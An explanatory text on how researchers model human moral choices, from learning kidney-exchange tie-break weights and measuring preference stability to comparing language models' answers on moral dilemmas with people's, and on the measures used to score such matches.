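A kidney exchange is for patients who have a willing donor but cannot accept that donor's kidney. Two such patients can swap donors if each is compatible with the other's donor. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a type B donor, while two others each have blood type B and a type A donor. The first patient can swap with either of the others, but not both. Either swap produces two transplants, so if an algorithm only maximises the number of transplants, details of the software determine which swap it picks.

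In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020; earlier version presented in 2018), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues proposed learning from the public how to break such ties. They first asked 100 people online which patient features a kidney policy morally ought to consider. The four most common answers were age (80 mentions), health-related behaviour such as diet and drug use (53), general health (44) and having dependants (18). The instructions gave age as an example, which probably raised its count.

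The team then gave each of the top three features two possible values, which made eight kinds of patient. Another 289 people chose between the patients in every possible pair, making 28 choices each and 8,092 in total. They took seven minutes on average, or about 15 seconds per choice.

To turn these choices into weights, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each kind of patient i a score pᵢ such that

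P(i chosen over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

This is the same logistic curve that Agrawal and colleagues fitted to the Moral Machine data, with the logarithm of the score as the patient's value.

| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Skin cancer in remission | How often chosen | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | No | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | Yes | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | No | 63.2% | 0.103 |
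| 70 | 1 drink a month | No | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Yes | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | Yes | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | No | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Yes | 6.4% | 0.003 |

The model predicts, for example, that 1/(1 + 0.236), or 81%, of people would choose the first patient over the second.

Freedman and colleagues also calculated scores from the three features alone, but their published table seems to list these in the wrong rows. It ranks the young heavy drinker above the young cancer patient, although people preferred the cancer patient. If the scores are reassigned in order of the patients' ID numbers, each feature multiplies a patient's score by a fixed amount: 0.09 for being 70, 0.13 for heavy drinking and 0.29 for cancer. The ranking then matches the table above exactly. The apparent error does not affect the rest of the research,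 which uses the other set of scores.

The adapted algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then chooses the set of swaps with the highest total score among those that achieve this number. A high-scoring patient can therefore never displace two others. The participants had not compared different numbers of patients, so the researchers thought it wrong to use the scores for such trade-offs.

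The team ran 20 simulations of a kidney exchange over five years, with pairs joining and leaving every day and about half of the planned matches falling through. The standard algorithm matched about 62% of patients of every kind. The adapted algorithm matched about the same share overall, but it matched the top-ranked patients nearly twice as often as the bottom-ranked ones. Most of this change was among pairs that are hard to match, such as those with a type O patient. For other pairs, the two algorithms gave similar results.

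The results barely changed when the researchers replaced the scores with nearly equal numbers in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993. This is reassuring, since the first patient's score is four times the second's only because people usually chose the first, not because they thought saving the first was four times as important. The ranking also pools the answers of 289 people, so even a good deal of random inconsistency in each person's choices would probably not change it much. Freedman and colleagues still do not recommend using the ranking in a real exchange without involving doctors, patients and donors.

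### Asking the same people again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 questions, six of which appeared in every session. The researchers changed which patient was on the left and the order of the features to make repeated questions harder to recognise. They analysed answers from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second, which used more features and asked each repeated question twice per session.

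Three of the six repeated questions were meant to be easy and three hard. In one hard question, patient A would gain 10 years of life, has waited five years for a kidney, supports an elderly dependant and is underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years of life, has waited three years, has no dependants, is obese and would be able to work longer hours.

The researchers defined a person's stability on a question as the share of times the person gave their most common answer. In the first study, the hard questions had stabilities of 90% to 95%. In the second study, average stability was 86% to 88% on the hard questions and at least 99% on the easy ones. Only five of the 52 people in the second study always gave the same answer to each of the six questions.

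This measure makes people look slightly more stable than they are. Someone who decided by coin toss on all 20 occasions would score about 59% on average, not 50%, because one side usually comes up more often by chance.

Carelessness does not seem to be the main reason people's answers changed. The researchers discarded sessions in which people failed an attention check, and people took longer when they departed from their usual answer. On the question about patients A and B, they averaged 13.7 seconds for unusual answers and 9.1 for usual ones. Answers were also less stable when a person's fitted weights gave the two patients similar values (r = .43 between stability and the difference in value). A random-utility model predicts this, since a small random influence can change the choice when the values are close. But part of the correlation may come from the fitting itself, because the repeated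 answers helped to determine the weights. If someone keeps switching between two patients, the patients' fitted values will tend to be closer.

People also change their answers to dilemmas that don't involve kidneys. Boerstler and colleagues cite research by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong in which 8% to 20% of participants changed their answers to dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. Researchers tested MoralDM on dilemmas of this kind. Bartels found that even protected values were unstable when he asked about them twice.

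### How changed answers limit a model's accuracy

Suppose someone answers the same question in ten sessions and chooses patient A eight times and patient B twice. A model that always predicts A is right 80% of the time. No model can do better unless it can predict when the person will choose B. This 80% is the noise ceiling for that person and question.

A model that has seen only one session faces a further problem, because that session may have caught the unusual answer. If the person's answers vary independently, a model that simply repeats the answer from one session will be right in another with probability

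0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

The two sessions disagree the other 32% of the time. More generally, if a person's answers in two sessions disagree with probability d, the noise ceiling is

(1 + √(1 − 2d)) / 2,

which gives 80% when d is 0.32. A model can reach this ceiling and still be a perfect description of the person. If it gives patient A a probability of 80%, for instance, nothing is wrong with it, although one in five of its predictions will fail.

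The ceiling on accuracy also depends on whether the model can predict different answers for different people. On the question about patients A and B, people chose A 52.9% of the time overall, so a model that predicts the same answer for everybody can be right only that often. A model with a separate prediction for each person could reach about 86%. Most of the first model's errors therefore come from lasting disagreement between people. The ceiling of about 80% that Agrawal and colleagues estimated for the Moral Machine also applies to models that predict the same answer for everybody, so a model with enough data on each user might exceed it.

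Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and checked how often two models would choose the same patient across all possible pairs of patients. As a baseline, they did the same for a simulated person who always followed fixed rules. The figures below are from the second study and use random forests, which combine many decision trees.

| Models compared | Average agreement |
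|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 79.6% |
| Different people, all sessions | 73.4% |
| Simulated person with fixed rules, different sessions | 88.6% |

The models of the simulated person disagreed 11% of the time only because 60 answers are too few to identify the rules exactly. About half of the 20% disagreement for real people could therefore arise without anyone changing their mind.

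The researchers were surprised that people agreed with themselves only about six percentage points more than with each other. The gap would probably be wider with equal amounts of data, because the models of different people were trained on every session, while each model in the first row was trained on only one.

### How people explain their choices

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about kidney allocation and asked them to talk through three choices, two of them from Boerstler's hard questions. The interviews suggest that some people follow rules that a linear model (a weighted sum of features) cannot represent.

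Half of the participants used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature. Some cared whether a patient had any dependants but not how many, whereas in a linear model a second child must add as much to a patient's value as the first. Others ignored time on the waiting list until it reached about five years, having learned that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Two participants thought that children mattered only if the patient or the children were young, so the weight they gave one feature depended on another.

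A modeller can repair these failures by adding features, such as a yes-or-no entry for having dependants, but needs to know which ones each person uses. A different kind of rule causes more trouble. One participant looked first at years of life gained and considered dependants "only if the first factor is close". Suppose "close" means a difference of five years or less, and take three invented patients:

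| Patient | Years gained | Dependants |
|---|---|---|
| P | 20 | 0 |
| Q | 16 | 1 |
| R | 12 | 2 |

This rule selects Q over P and R over Q because the years in each pair are close, so it decides by dependants. But it selects P over R because a difference of eight years is not close. No model that gives each patient a single score can reproduce all three choices.

The interviews also provide some support for linear models. When participants saw descriptions of five strategies, many said that weighting the features and adding them up was closest to their own, though they could not give exact weights. Some also assigned points to the patients as they talked.

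Four of the 20 participants changed their opinions during the interview. One had said that a patient's ability to work should not matter, then decided that it was a sign of quality of life. In a survey that recorded only choices, this change would look like inconsistency, although the participant had a reason for it. Still, people's explanations of their reasoning may not describe how they choose, and three choices per person are too few to check whether they do.

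### More sessions, better questions and richer models

One response is to collect more sessions. In the earlier example, a model that used the most common answer from three sessions would be right about 74% of the time, up from 68%. More sessions can also help to separate a change of view from noise, which *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) aimed to do. The study analysed 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions, usually about two days apart. Depending on the question, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when each patient was better than the other in some respects. Answers were again less stable on harder questions, this time with difficulty estimated from weights fitted only to the questions that were not repeated.

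Models fitted to sessions further apart agreed less (ρ = −.12). Random noise would not depend on the gap between sessions, so some people probably did change how they decided, though the correlation is weak. People with stable answers came to rely more on the feature they considered most important. They may have been settling on a considered view or getting tired, and Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which from choices alone.

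The people whose answers and fitted models were least stable were also the hardest to predict. One type of personal model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for them than for the most stable group. In three of four tests, errors for the least stable people also became more frequent as time passed after training.

Another response is to let people decline to choose. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) let 62 people answer "flip a coin" when choosing between two patients, while 60 others had to pick one. The first group chose the coin 30% of the time, and 89% of their remaining answers went to the more popular patient. Counting each coin flip as half a vote for each patient lowers this to 77%. The figure for people who had to choose was 83%, so neither leaving out the coin flips nor splitting them evenly reproduces the forced answers. If the groups were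 otherwise alike, people who would have preferred the coin still leaned towards the more popular patient, choosing that patient about 71% of the time when they had to decide.

Software can also choose each question based on a person's earlier answers, a method called active learning. The most informative questions are usually close calls, which people also answer least consistently. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) therefore concludes that the method's value depends on how much a person's answers are likely to vary.

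People could instead check the model themselves. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a method for putting a model's inferences into plain language so that people can edit them, and tests it on moral dilemmas with 450 participants. This could reveal reasons that people's choices don't show, but people may approve a description that is wrong. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that people who compared AI responses for training did not notice when researchers swapped their stated preferences.

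The third response is to use richer models. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that transforms each feature and then adds up the results. The model can learn a threshold from a person's choices, or let the effect of one feature depend on another. In the model fitted to one participant in Boerstler's first study, having any dependants mattered much more than how many, and years of life gained counted only for patients with no dependants.

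| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (linear) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Richer model | 90% | 90% | 89% |

The richer model was clearly more accurate for the simulated people, who followed rules taken from the interviews, but it had almost no advantage for real people. Perhaps few real people used such rules, or the rules rarely changed which patient they chose. There was also little room for improvement. Average stability on the repeated questions was 96% in the first study and 93% in the second, so if the other questions were about as stable, both models were already within a few percentage points of the highest accuracy possible.

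The richer model still gives each patient a single score, so it cannot reproduce the circular choices among P, Q and R. Tests with randomly generated pairs may rarely reveal this failure. A better test would show people sets of three patients like these, several times each, and check whether their choices stay circular.

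## Language models compared with human answers to dilemmas

The kidney models learned from people's choices between patients, and researchers tested them on more choices of the same kind. A language model instead learns from a huge collection of writing to continue text. Its developers then train it to work as a chatbot, usually with no particular dilemma in mind. It also accepts the convoy story in ordinary prose, so nobody has to encode the story, as Dehghani and colleagues did for MoralDM.

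This removes one source of tailorability but adds another, because a model's answer can depend on how the researcher words the question. The researcher can also ask for a choice, a rating or a prediction of what most people would do, and the same model may give inconsistent answers. A model's training text may also include the dilemma and a report of how people answered it.

Delphi, a language model that Liwei Jiang and colleagues presented in 2021, falls between the two kinds of system. They trained it for moral judgement on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains 1.7 million human responses according to *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024). Agreement between Delphi and people therefore measures how well a model learns from examples of moral judgement. Most later studies test general-purpose chatbots, whose agreement with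 people is less certain in advance.

### Refusing to act, or just saying "no"

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares omission bias in people and language models. In the first study, 285 people from a representative US sample and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct) answered 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems about cooperation. One dilemma was whether to allow medically assisted suicide. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. In the cooperation problems, such as saving water during a drought, the models chose the altruistic option more often than people did.

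Models with such a strong omission bias could do very well on MoralDM's test, since "do nothing" was the right answer to all twelve of Ritov and Baron's dilemmas. If 60% of people refuse to act and a model refuses every time, the model gets full marks for matching the majority, even though its bias is stronger than theirs.

The second study, with 474 new participants, reworded the dilemmas in logically equivalent ways. The models leaned towards answering "no", even when this reversed their decision. For example, a model with this bias may answer "no" both when asked whether an official should divert the convoy and when asked whether the official should leave it on its route. A researcher who asked only the first question would mistake the answer for omission bias. People's answers were much more stable. A third study, with 491 people, found that the models showed the same biases on everyday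 dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where users describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong.

Cheung and colleagues then compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version with chatbot training had both biases, while the version without it had neither. Centaur, a version with extra training on data from psychology experiments, also had neither. This suggests that chatbot training causes the biases, at least in this family of models. Centaur's result is weaker evidence, because its extra training could have taught it how experimental subjects tend to answer.

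*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports a lean towards "no", whether the word meant agreement or disagreement. Newer models are more varied. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, on 20 dilemmas. Let p₊ be the probability that a model favours the option with the better outcome when "yes" means favouring it, and p₋ the probability when "no" means favouring it. The bias is

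b = p₊ − p₋.

A consistent model scores 0, and one that always says "no" scores −1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning mode off averaged −0.91 when "yes" came first in the list of answers, although this figure is based on fewer usable answers than planned. Huang also reversed the order of the answers, and attributed −0.70 of the bias to the words "yes" and "no" and −0.21 to their position.

GPT-5.6-Luna scored only −0.08 with no reasoning, presumably because a pull away from the word "yes" offset a tendency to affirm whatever the question proposed. Huang found this tendency by replacing "yes" and "no" with the neutral labels A and B. The model then leaned towards approving when asked about approval and opposing when asked about opposition. This bias was 0.42 on the same scale and fell to 0.22 with more reasoning. Claude Opus 5 at its maximum reasoning setting had only small biases of every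 kind.

Huang also let models state their decisions in their own words and had two other models classify the answers. The classifications agreed 99.3% of the time, and the decisions correlated well with the same models' ratings on numerical scales (median r = 0.87). Models can therefore give fairly stable answers when the answer format does not distort them. Huang did not set out to compare the models with people, so these results do not show whether newer models still favour inaction more than people do.

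*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* tested ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet with the same questions people had answered in earlier experiments, and repeated a question if a model declined to choose. Using identical wording is sensible, but it doesn't create the same conditions for both groups if the word "no" itself makes a model, but not a person, more likely to choose an answer. A better comparison would give both groups several equivalent versions of each question.

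### Trolley problems in 107 languages

*The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 dilemmas like the Moral Machine's. The models broadly shared people's preference for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but their choices tended to be more extreme. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) then found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers, and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements could not be upheld.

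Jin and colleagues tried to reduce such effects by presenting every dilemma in both orders. They wrote 460 dilemmas about a self-driving car and translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate, which made 98,440 versions counting both orders. To discourage refusals, they wrote the start of the model's answer, saying that the car "should save" one of the groups. They tested 19 models, which were GPT-3, GPT-4, GPT-4o mini and versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Phi and Qwen.

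The researchers calculated how often each model favoured, for example, the young over the elderly, and measured how much its preferences on six features, including age, differed from people's. A score of 0 means perfect agreement, and the worst possible score is 2.45. Only three models scored below 0.6, all versions of Llama 3 or 3.1. GPT-4o mini differed most from people.

Even the models that Jin and colleagues single out as best aligned probably score no better than a coin flip would. A model that misses human preferences by 24.5 percentage points on every feature scores 0.6. Moral Machine users favoured the young over the elderly by 49 points, roughly 74.5% to 25.5%, so a coin flip would miss by 24.5 points on age. It would miss by less on gender and fitness, where people's preferences were weaker, so its overall score would probably be about 0.6 or better, as good as those models' scores.

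The scoring also penalises some models for a setting the researchers chose. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to zero, so each model returned its most likely answer. Suppose that in every dilemma 80% of people would save humans over pets, and a model gives that choice an 80% probability. At zero temperature, the model will save the humans every time and look more extreme than people. GPT-4o mini did save humans over animals every time, which Jin and colleagues describe as a lack of diversity. Asking each question many times at a higher temperature would show how much of this result came from the setting.

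Models did not generally agree with people more in widely spoken languages. Llama 3.1 70B, for instance, scored 0.58 in English and 0.37 in Luxembourgish. Rewording the dilemmas mattered more. In a test of two Llama models in 14 languages, at least four of five paraphrases produced the same answer for 76% of the dilemmas, far more than the 37.5% expected from coin flips. In the remaining quarter or so, the wording changed at least two of the five answers.

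### Dilemmas that divide people

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compares how language models and people divide between two verdicts on the same dilemmas. Its Moral Dilemma Dataset has 1,618 dilemmas from the forum "Am I the Asshole?" and 51,776 judgements by the forum's users, an average of 32 per dilemma. The researchers asked each model about each dilemma as many times as people had judged it. If 70% of people judged the behaviour acceptable and the model did so in 95% of its answers, the model's error was 25 percentage points.

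One study tested ten models: GPT-4o mini, o1, o3-mini, three Claude models, Llama 3 70B, Mistral Large, Qwen 1.5 72B and DBRX. The best model, o1, differed from the human answers by 23 points on average, and a panel that pooled answers from several models differed by 22. The models matched human answers well when nearly everyone agreed but poorly when people were divided, and they often gave the same verdict almost every time.

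The dataset has about equal numbers of dilemmas at each level of agreement from 50% to 100%, so a program that always predicted an even split would miss by about 25 points on average. A program that always gave the majority's verdict would miss by the same amount, even though it would match the majority on every dilemma. The models were therefore only slightly better than either program at predicting how people divided.

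Russo and colleagues improved the results with a method called Dynamic Moral Profiling. They identified the moral values that people mentioned when explaining their verdicts, such as honesty or autonomy, and worked out how common each value was for each topic. Before each answer, the program draws a few values at random from the distribution for the dilemma's topic and prompts the model to judge by them, so one answer might give most weight to honesty and the next to family harmony. This cut the average miss from 22 points to 8.

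An even split can't explain an error of only 8 points, so the method must also have captured some of the difference between divisive dilemmas and easy ones. But the researchers built the value profiles from explanations in the same dataset, so a test on new dilemmas would be more convincing. The 5-point error for the most divided dilemmas is puzzlingly low, because even a perfect simulation that drew 32 answers at random would miss an evenly divided group by about 7 points through chance alone. A larger number of judgements for those dilemmas might explain this.

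### Dilemmas the models may have read

Using published dilemmas helped protect MoralDM's test against tailorability, but it weakens a test of a language model. Textbooks and articles describe the trolley problem along with the usual human response, so a model can match people by reproducing the response it learned. It might instead reproduce the arguments of philosophers, who don't always agree with experimental subjects, so overlap with the training text can lower a match as well as raise it.

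Jin and colleagues argue that their models could not have seen the test dilemmas, because these were new combinations of characters, generated and translated for the study. That rules out memorising a particular item, but the models could still have learned the general result from reports of the Moral Machine, which had been public for years. A model that has learned that people prefer to save the young can apply this to any dilemma between a boy and an elderly man.

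Russo and colleagues took more precautions. They collected posts from the second half of 2024, after the cutoff date for the GPT models' training text. They then had GPT-4o mini rewrite each post to remove the forum's distinctive language, and discarded every dilemma that the same model could still identify as coming from the forum, which left only 7.2%.

But the rewriting also meant that people judged the original posts while the models judged a retelling, which may have lost a revealing detail or softened the author's tone. This could account for some of the disagreement between them. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) describe a way to measure such effects. They make small edits to forum dilemmas, change the point of view, or add persuasive cues, while keeping the underlying conflict the same.

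Huang kept the published wording of 19 of the 20 dilemmas and acknowledges that models may have seen them in training. Prior exposure matters less for Huang's main results, which compare a model's answers to different versions of one question, than it would for a comparison with people. To test whether models recall the convoy dilemma, researchers could change its numbers and compare the models' harm thresholds with those of new human subjects. A model that had learned only that people refuse to divert the trucks would probably not change its answer at the same point as people.

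### What is right, what people do and what the model chooses

A model may be able to predict people's choices without making the same choices itself. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) examines this with stories in which someone witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary. The crime has one of four levels of severity, and the culprit ranges from a stranger to a family member. The researchers asked whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, and "Do you report it in that situation?"

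The six models were Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, Qwen3 30B and DeepSeek-V3.1. On average, they answered more than 90% of the time that reporting the crime is right, and at a similarly high rate that they would report it themselves. But they predicted that people would report it only about half the time, and less often when the culprit was a friend or relative. In one example, the witness's best friend breaks into a house to steal valuables. The o3-mini model answered that reporting the friend is right, but that people do not do it.

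The models' choices therefore resemble their moral judgements more than their predictions. It is less clear that the models differ from people in this respect. People also give different answers about what they should and would do, and many might say they would report a friend when they would not. The question is also odd for a chatbot, which has no best friend and may treat "Do you report it?" as a request for advice.

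The study also does not establish that the predictions are accurate. To check them, the researchers asked four annotators whether the crime in each of 80 cases should be reported. They then used these answers about what is right to assess the models' predictions of what people do. The annotators were unanimous in 61% of cases. The predictions correlated with their answers but differed from them by 23 percentage points on average. A proper test would ask a larger group all three questions and, if possible, compare their answers with records of how often witnesses report crimes.

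The choice of question matters when a model is used in place of human subjects. A researcher who asked these models what they would do would conclude that witnesses almost always report their relatives. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, warn against replacing human participants with models.

### Adding up good and bad acts

Agrawal and colleagues' model of the Moral Machine data adds up weights for the people on each side. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models judge a person's character similarly, by adding up the person's acts. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.

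The models first compared people who had each done one thing, and chose the morally better person. From these choices, the researchers gave each of 229 acts an Elo rating, the kind of score used for chess players. The models then compared people who had each done two things, and the researchers used those choices to rate 160 pairs of acts. If the models judge a pair by adding up its acts, the pair's rating should follow from the sum of the two acts' ratings.

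The sum of the two acts' ratings explained 73% of the variation in the pairs' ratings, but extreme acts counted for more than the sum predicted. Some pairs combined a great virtue with a minor wrong, such as pulling a stranger and a baby from a burning car and drinking with a colleague during working hours. Others combined two minor virtues, such as enforcing a rule and giving a homeless person a sandwich. The two kinds of pair had almost the same summed rating, but the first kind rated 35 points higher on average, and all ten models showed a difference in this direction.

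That is a consistent effect but a small one. On the Elo scale, a lead of d points gives an expected win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

which is 55% when d is 35. An additive model would thus be a good approximation for most comparisons and would fail mainly on close ones.

In the human test, 25 participants each answered the same ten questions. On five questions where one person's acts had a much higher total rating, participants agreed with the models' ranking in 114 of 125 choices, or 91%. On the other five, which tested the extra weight the models give to extreme acts, they agreed in 78 of 125, or 62%. The 95% confidence interval for the 62% figure is 49% to 76%, so people may share this tendency or be evenly divided.

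Each of the 25 people made ten of the 250 choices, so the choices are not independent evidence. Asking the same people more questions would give more information about them but little about how other people judge. A majority favoured the models' choice on all five close questions. This would happen by chance about 3% of the time if each majority were an independent coin flip, but the same people answered all five questions, so the majorities were not independent.

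Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models agree with each other more than people do. Part of this difference may come from how they measured agreement. They counted individual votes for people but used the order of the final ratings for models, which always produces a winner even when the ratings are close. The models might also have looked divided if the researchers had asked them each of the five questions many times.

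### Adding a compromise

Most of these tests allow only two answers. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, added two more answers to each of 307 dilemmas. One was a compromise that kept something from both original options, as splitting the trucks between the camps would do in the convoy dilemma. The other reframed the problem, for example by bringing in someone the story had ignored. About half of the dilemmas came from film plots, and the rest concerned decisions that an AI system might face.

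Five people and 15 models judged each dilemma. The models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 and Qwen 3.5. Compromise was the most popular choice among people and most models. Choi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Guzmán and colleagues that fits this result. In it, 71% of 1,745 participants chose a compromise at least once in dilemmas about war. A forced choice between two options can therefore make people look more committed to a rule, or to the better overall outcome, than they are.

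People wrote the extra options for 164 of the dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143. Who wrote the options made a large difference to the models but not to people.

| Who chose | Chose an extra option written by people | Chose an extra option written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 62% |
| GPT-5 | 45% | 90% |
| Average of all 15 models | 41% | 82% |

The gap was almost as large for the other models as for GPT-5, so GPT-5 favouring its own work cannot fully explain it. The models may all favour a certain style of writing or reasoning. But the two sets of options belonged to different dilemmas, so differences between the dilemmas could also explain the gap. Giving each dilemma both a human-written and a GPT-5-written compromise would separate these explanations.

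Choi and colleagues also report that models agree with people more when people choose an extra option than when they choose an original one. In the dilemmas from films, for example, models chose an extra option 69% of the time when people did, but an original option only 50% of the time when people did. Most of this difference arises because the models chose extra options about 60% of the time overall. At that rate, they would match people's extra choices 60% of the time and people's original choices 40% of the time even if the models' choices were unrelated to people's. The models' actual agreement was only about 10 percentage points higher in each case.

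The 1,535 answers are enough to estimate how popular compromise is across the whole set, but five people per dilemma are too few to establish what most people prefer in any single one. If 60% of the population favours one of two options, a panel of five will give the other option a majority 32% of the time. With four options, two votes can be enough to win, and ties are common. A model that chose the population's favourite every time would therefore still be scored wrong on many of these dilemmas.

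## How the cases define and measure a match

MoralDM matched the majority on 15 of 16 dilemmas, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model reached a correlation of 0.97, and Agrawal and colleagues' final choice model predicted 76.8% of decisions. These scores cannot be used to rank the models, because the researchers calculated them in different ways and from different kinds of answers.

| Case | What people supplied | What the model gives | Measure | Dilemmas | New to the model? |
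|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoralDM (Dehghani and colleagues) | Choices, or ratings of whether to act | One choice | Majority match | 16 | Partly; four helped to set a threshold |
| Inferred intentions (Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues) | Yes-or-no judgements | A score from 0 to 1 | Correlation with averages | 11 arrangements | No |
| Moral Machine weights (Agrawal and colleagues) | Choices | A probability | Individual accuracy and penalised likelihood | Very many, with 15.2 million answers | Yes; a fifth of the data held back |
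| Threshold rule (Ryazanov and colleagues) | Confidence that someone should act | A direction of change | Differences in support | 2 stories in several versions | Yes |
| Universalisation (Levine and colleagues) | Yes-or-no judgements | A probability | Penalised likelihood | 1 story in 12 versions | No |
| Kidney allocation (Cousins and colleagues) | Repeated choices by each person | One choice per person | Individual accuracy | Up to 600 questions per person | Yes, but of the same kind |
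| Language models (Jin and colleagues) | Choices | One choice | Distance between preferences | 460 | New combinations of familiar characters |
| Language models (Russo and colleagues) | Verdicts | Repeated verdicts | Distance between shares | 1,618 | Mostly; recent posts, reworded |

None of these teams scored a model on harm thresholds. The number of dilemmas matters separately from the number of people. Another thousand people judging Kleiman-Weiner's 11 arrangements would make the averages more precise, but would not show how well the model predicts judgements of a twelfth.

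### The five measures

**Majority match** is the share of dilemmas in which the model picks the option most people chose. A dilemma that splits people 51 to 49 counts as much as one on which they nearly all agree.

**Individual accuracy** is the share of single answers that the model predicts correctly. Its upper limit is the noise ceiling, which differs between sets of dilemmas.

**Correlation with mean ratings** compares the model's outputs with the average human answer to each dilemma. It equals 1 when plotting one against the other gives a rising straight line. Adding a constant to all of the model's ratings, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change the correlation.

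**Likelihood** is the probability that the model gave to the whole set of answers people actually gave. A model with more adjustable parameters can usually raise it by fitting accidents in the data, so researchers subtract something for each parameter. Two common versions are

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L,

BIC = k ln T − 2 ln L,

where L is the likelihood at the best-fitting parameter values, k is the number of parameters and T is the number of answers. Lower scores are better. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, illustrate the need for a penalty with an extreme case, a model with one parameter for every choice a person made. It fits perfectly and predicts nothing.

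AIC's penalty for extra parameters has little effect in very large data sets. Agrawal's neural network had about 3,000 more parameters than the choice model it was first compared with, which added about 6,000 points to its AIC. That is at most 0.002 per decision in the test data, while the network's advantage was 0.053. Agrawal and colleagues therefore relied on decisions they had held back from fitting. Likelihood still reflected improvements that accuracy did not. When they added two-way combinations of principles, accuracy stayed at 76.4%, but AIC per decision fell from 1.019 to 1.003, because the model's probabilities improved without changing which option it rated more likely.

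**Distance between distributions** compares the share of people who give an answer with the share of the model's answers that are the same. Russo and colleagues measure the gap in each dilemma and then average the gaps. Jin and colleagues pool the dilemmas about each feature, such as age, before comparing, so errors in different dilemmas can cancel out. Suppose that in each dilemma about age, 75% of people would save the young. A model that always saves the young in three-quarters of these dilemmas and always saves the elderly in the rest also saves the young 75% of the time overall, so it gets a perfect score on age when the dilemmas are pooled. Its average gap across single dilemmas is 37.5 percentage points.

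### Three dilemmas, three models

Suppose in three dilemmas 55%, 60% and 90% of people refuse to act. Model A outputs "refuse" every time. Model B predicts refusal rates of 45%, 60% and 90%. Model C predicts 10%, 15% and 45%, each 45 points too low.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority match | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Individual accuracy | 68% | 65% | 32% |
| Correlation with people's refusal rates | Undefined | 0.98 | 1.00 |
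| Typical probability given to an actual answer | 0 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Average error in percentage points | 32 | 3 | 45 |

For the first two rows, each model's prediction is the answer to which it assigns the higher probability. The fourth row gives the geometric mean likelihood per answer, without a penalty for the number of parameters.

Each model comes first on at least one measure. Model A comes first on majority match and individual accuracy, although it treats a nearly even split the same as a near-consensus. Model B loses a point on the first dilemma because its estimate is 10 percentage points too low and falls below 50%. That loss is doubtful because, in a sample of 100 people from an evenly divided population, 55 or more would refuse about 18% of the time.

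C's predictions correlate perfectly with the human choices, even though they get the majority's choice wrong in every dilemma. A's correlation is undefined because its predictions never vary.

In the likelihood row, a single person who acts brings A's score to zero, because A gives acting a probability of zero. MoralDM would fail in the same way. A modeller can avoid this by assuming that people depart from the program's answer at some fixed rate. For A the best rate is 32%, which raises the score to 0.54, not far below B's. A rate of 5% would give 0.37, worse than the 0.50 of a coin toss. Even a model that predicted the exact percentages would score only 0.57, which is why Wilson and Collins consider this measure of limited use as an absolute standard when people's choices are partly random.

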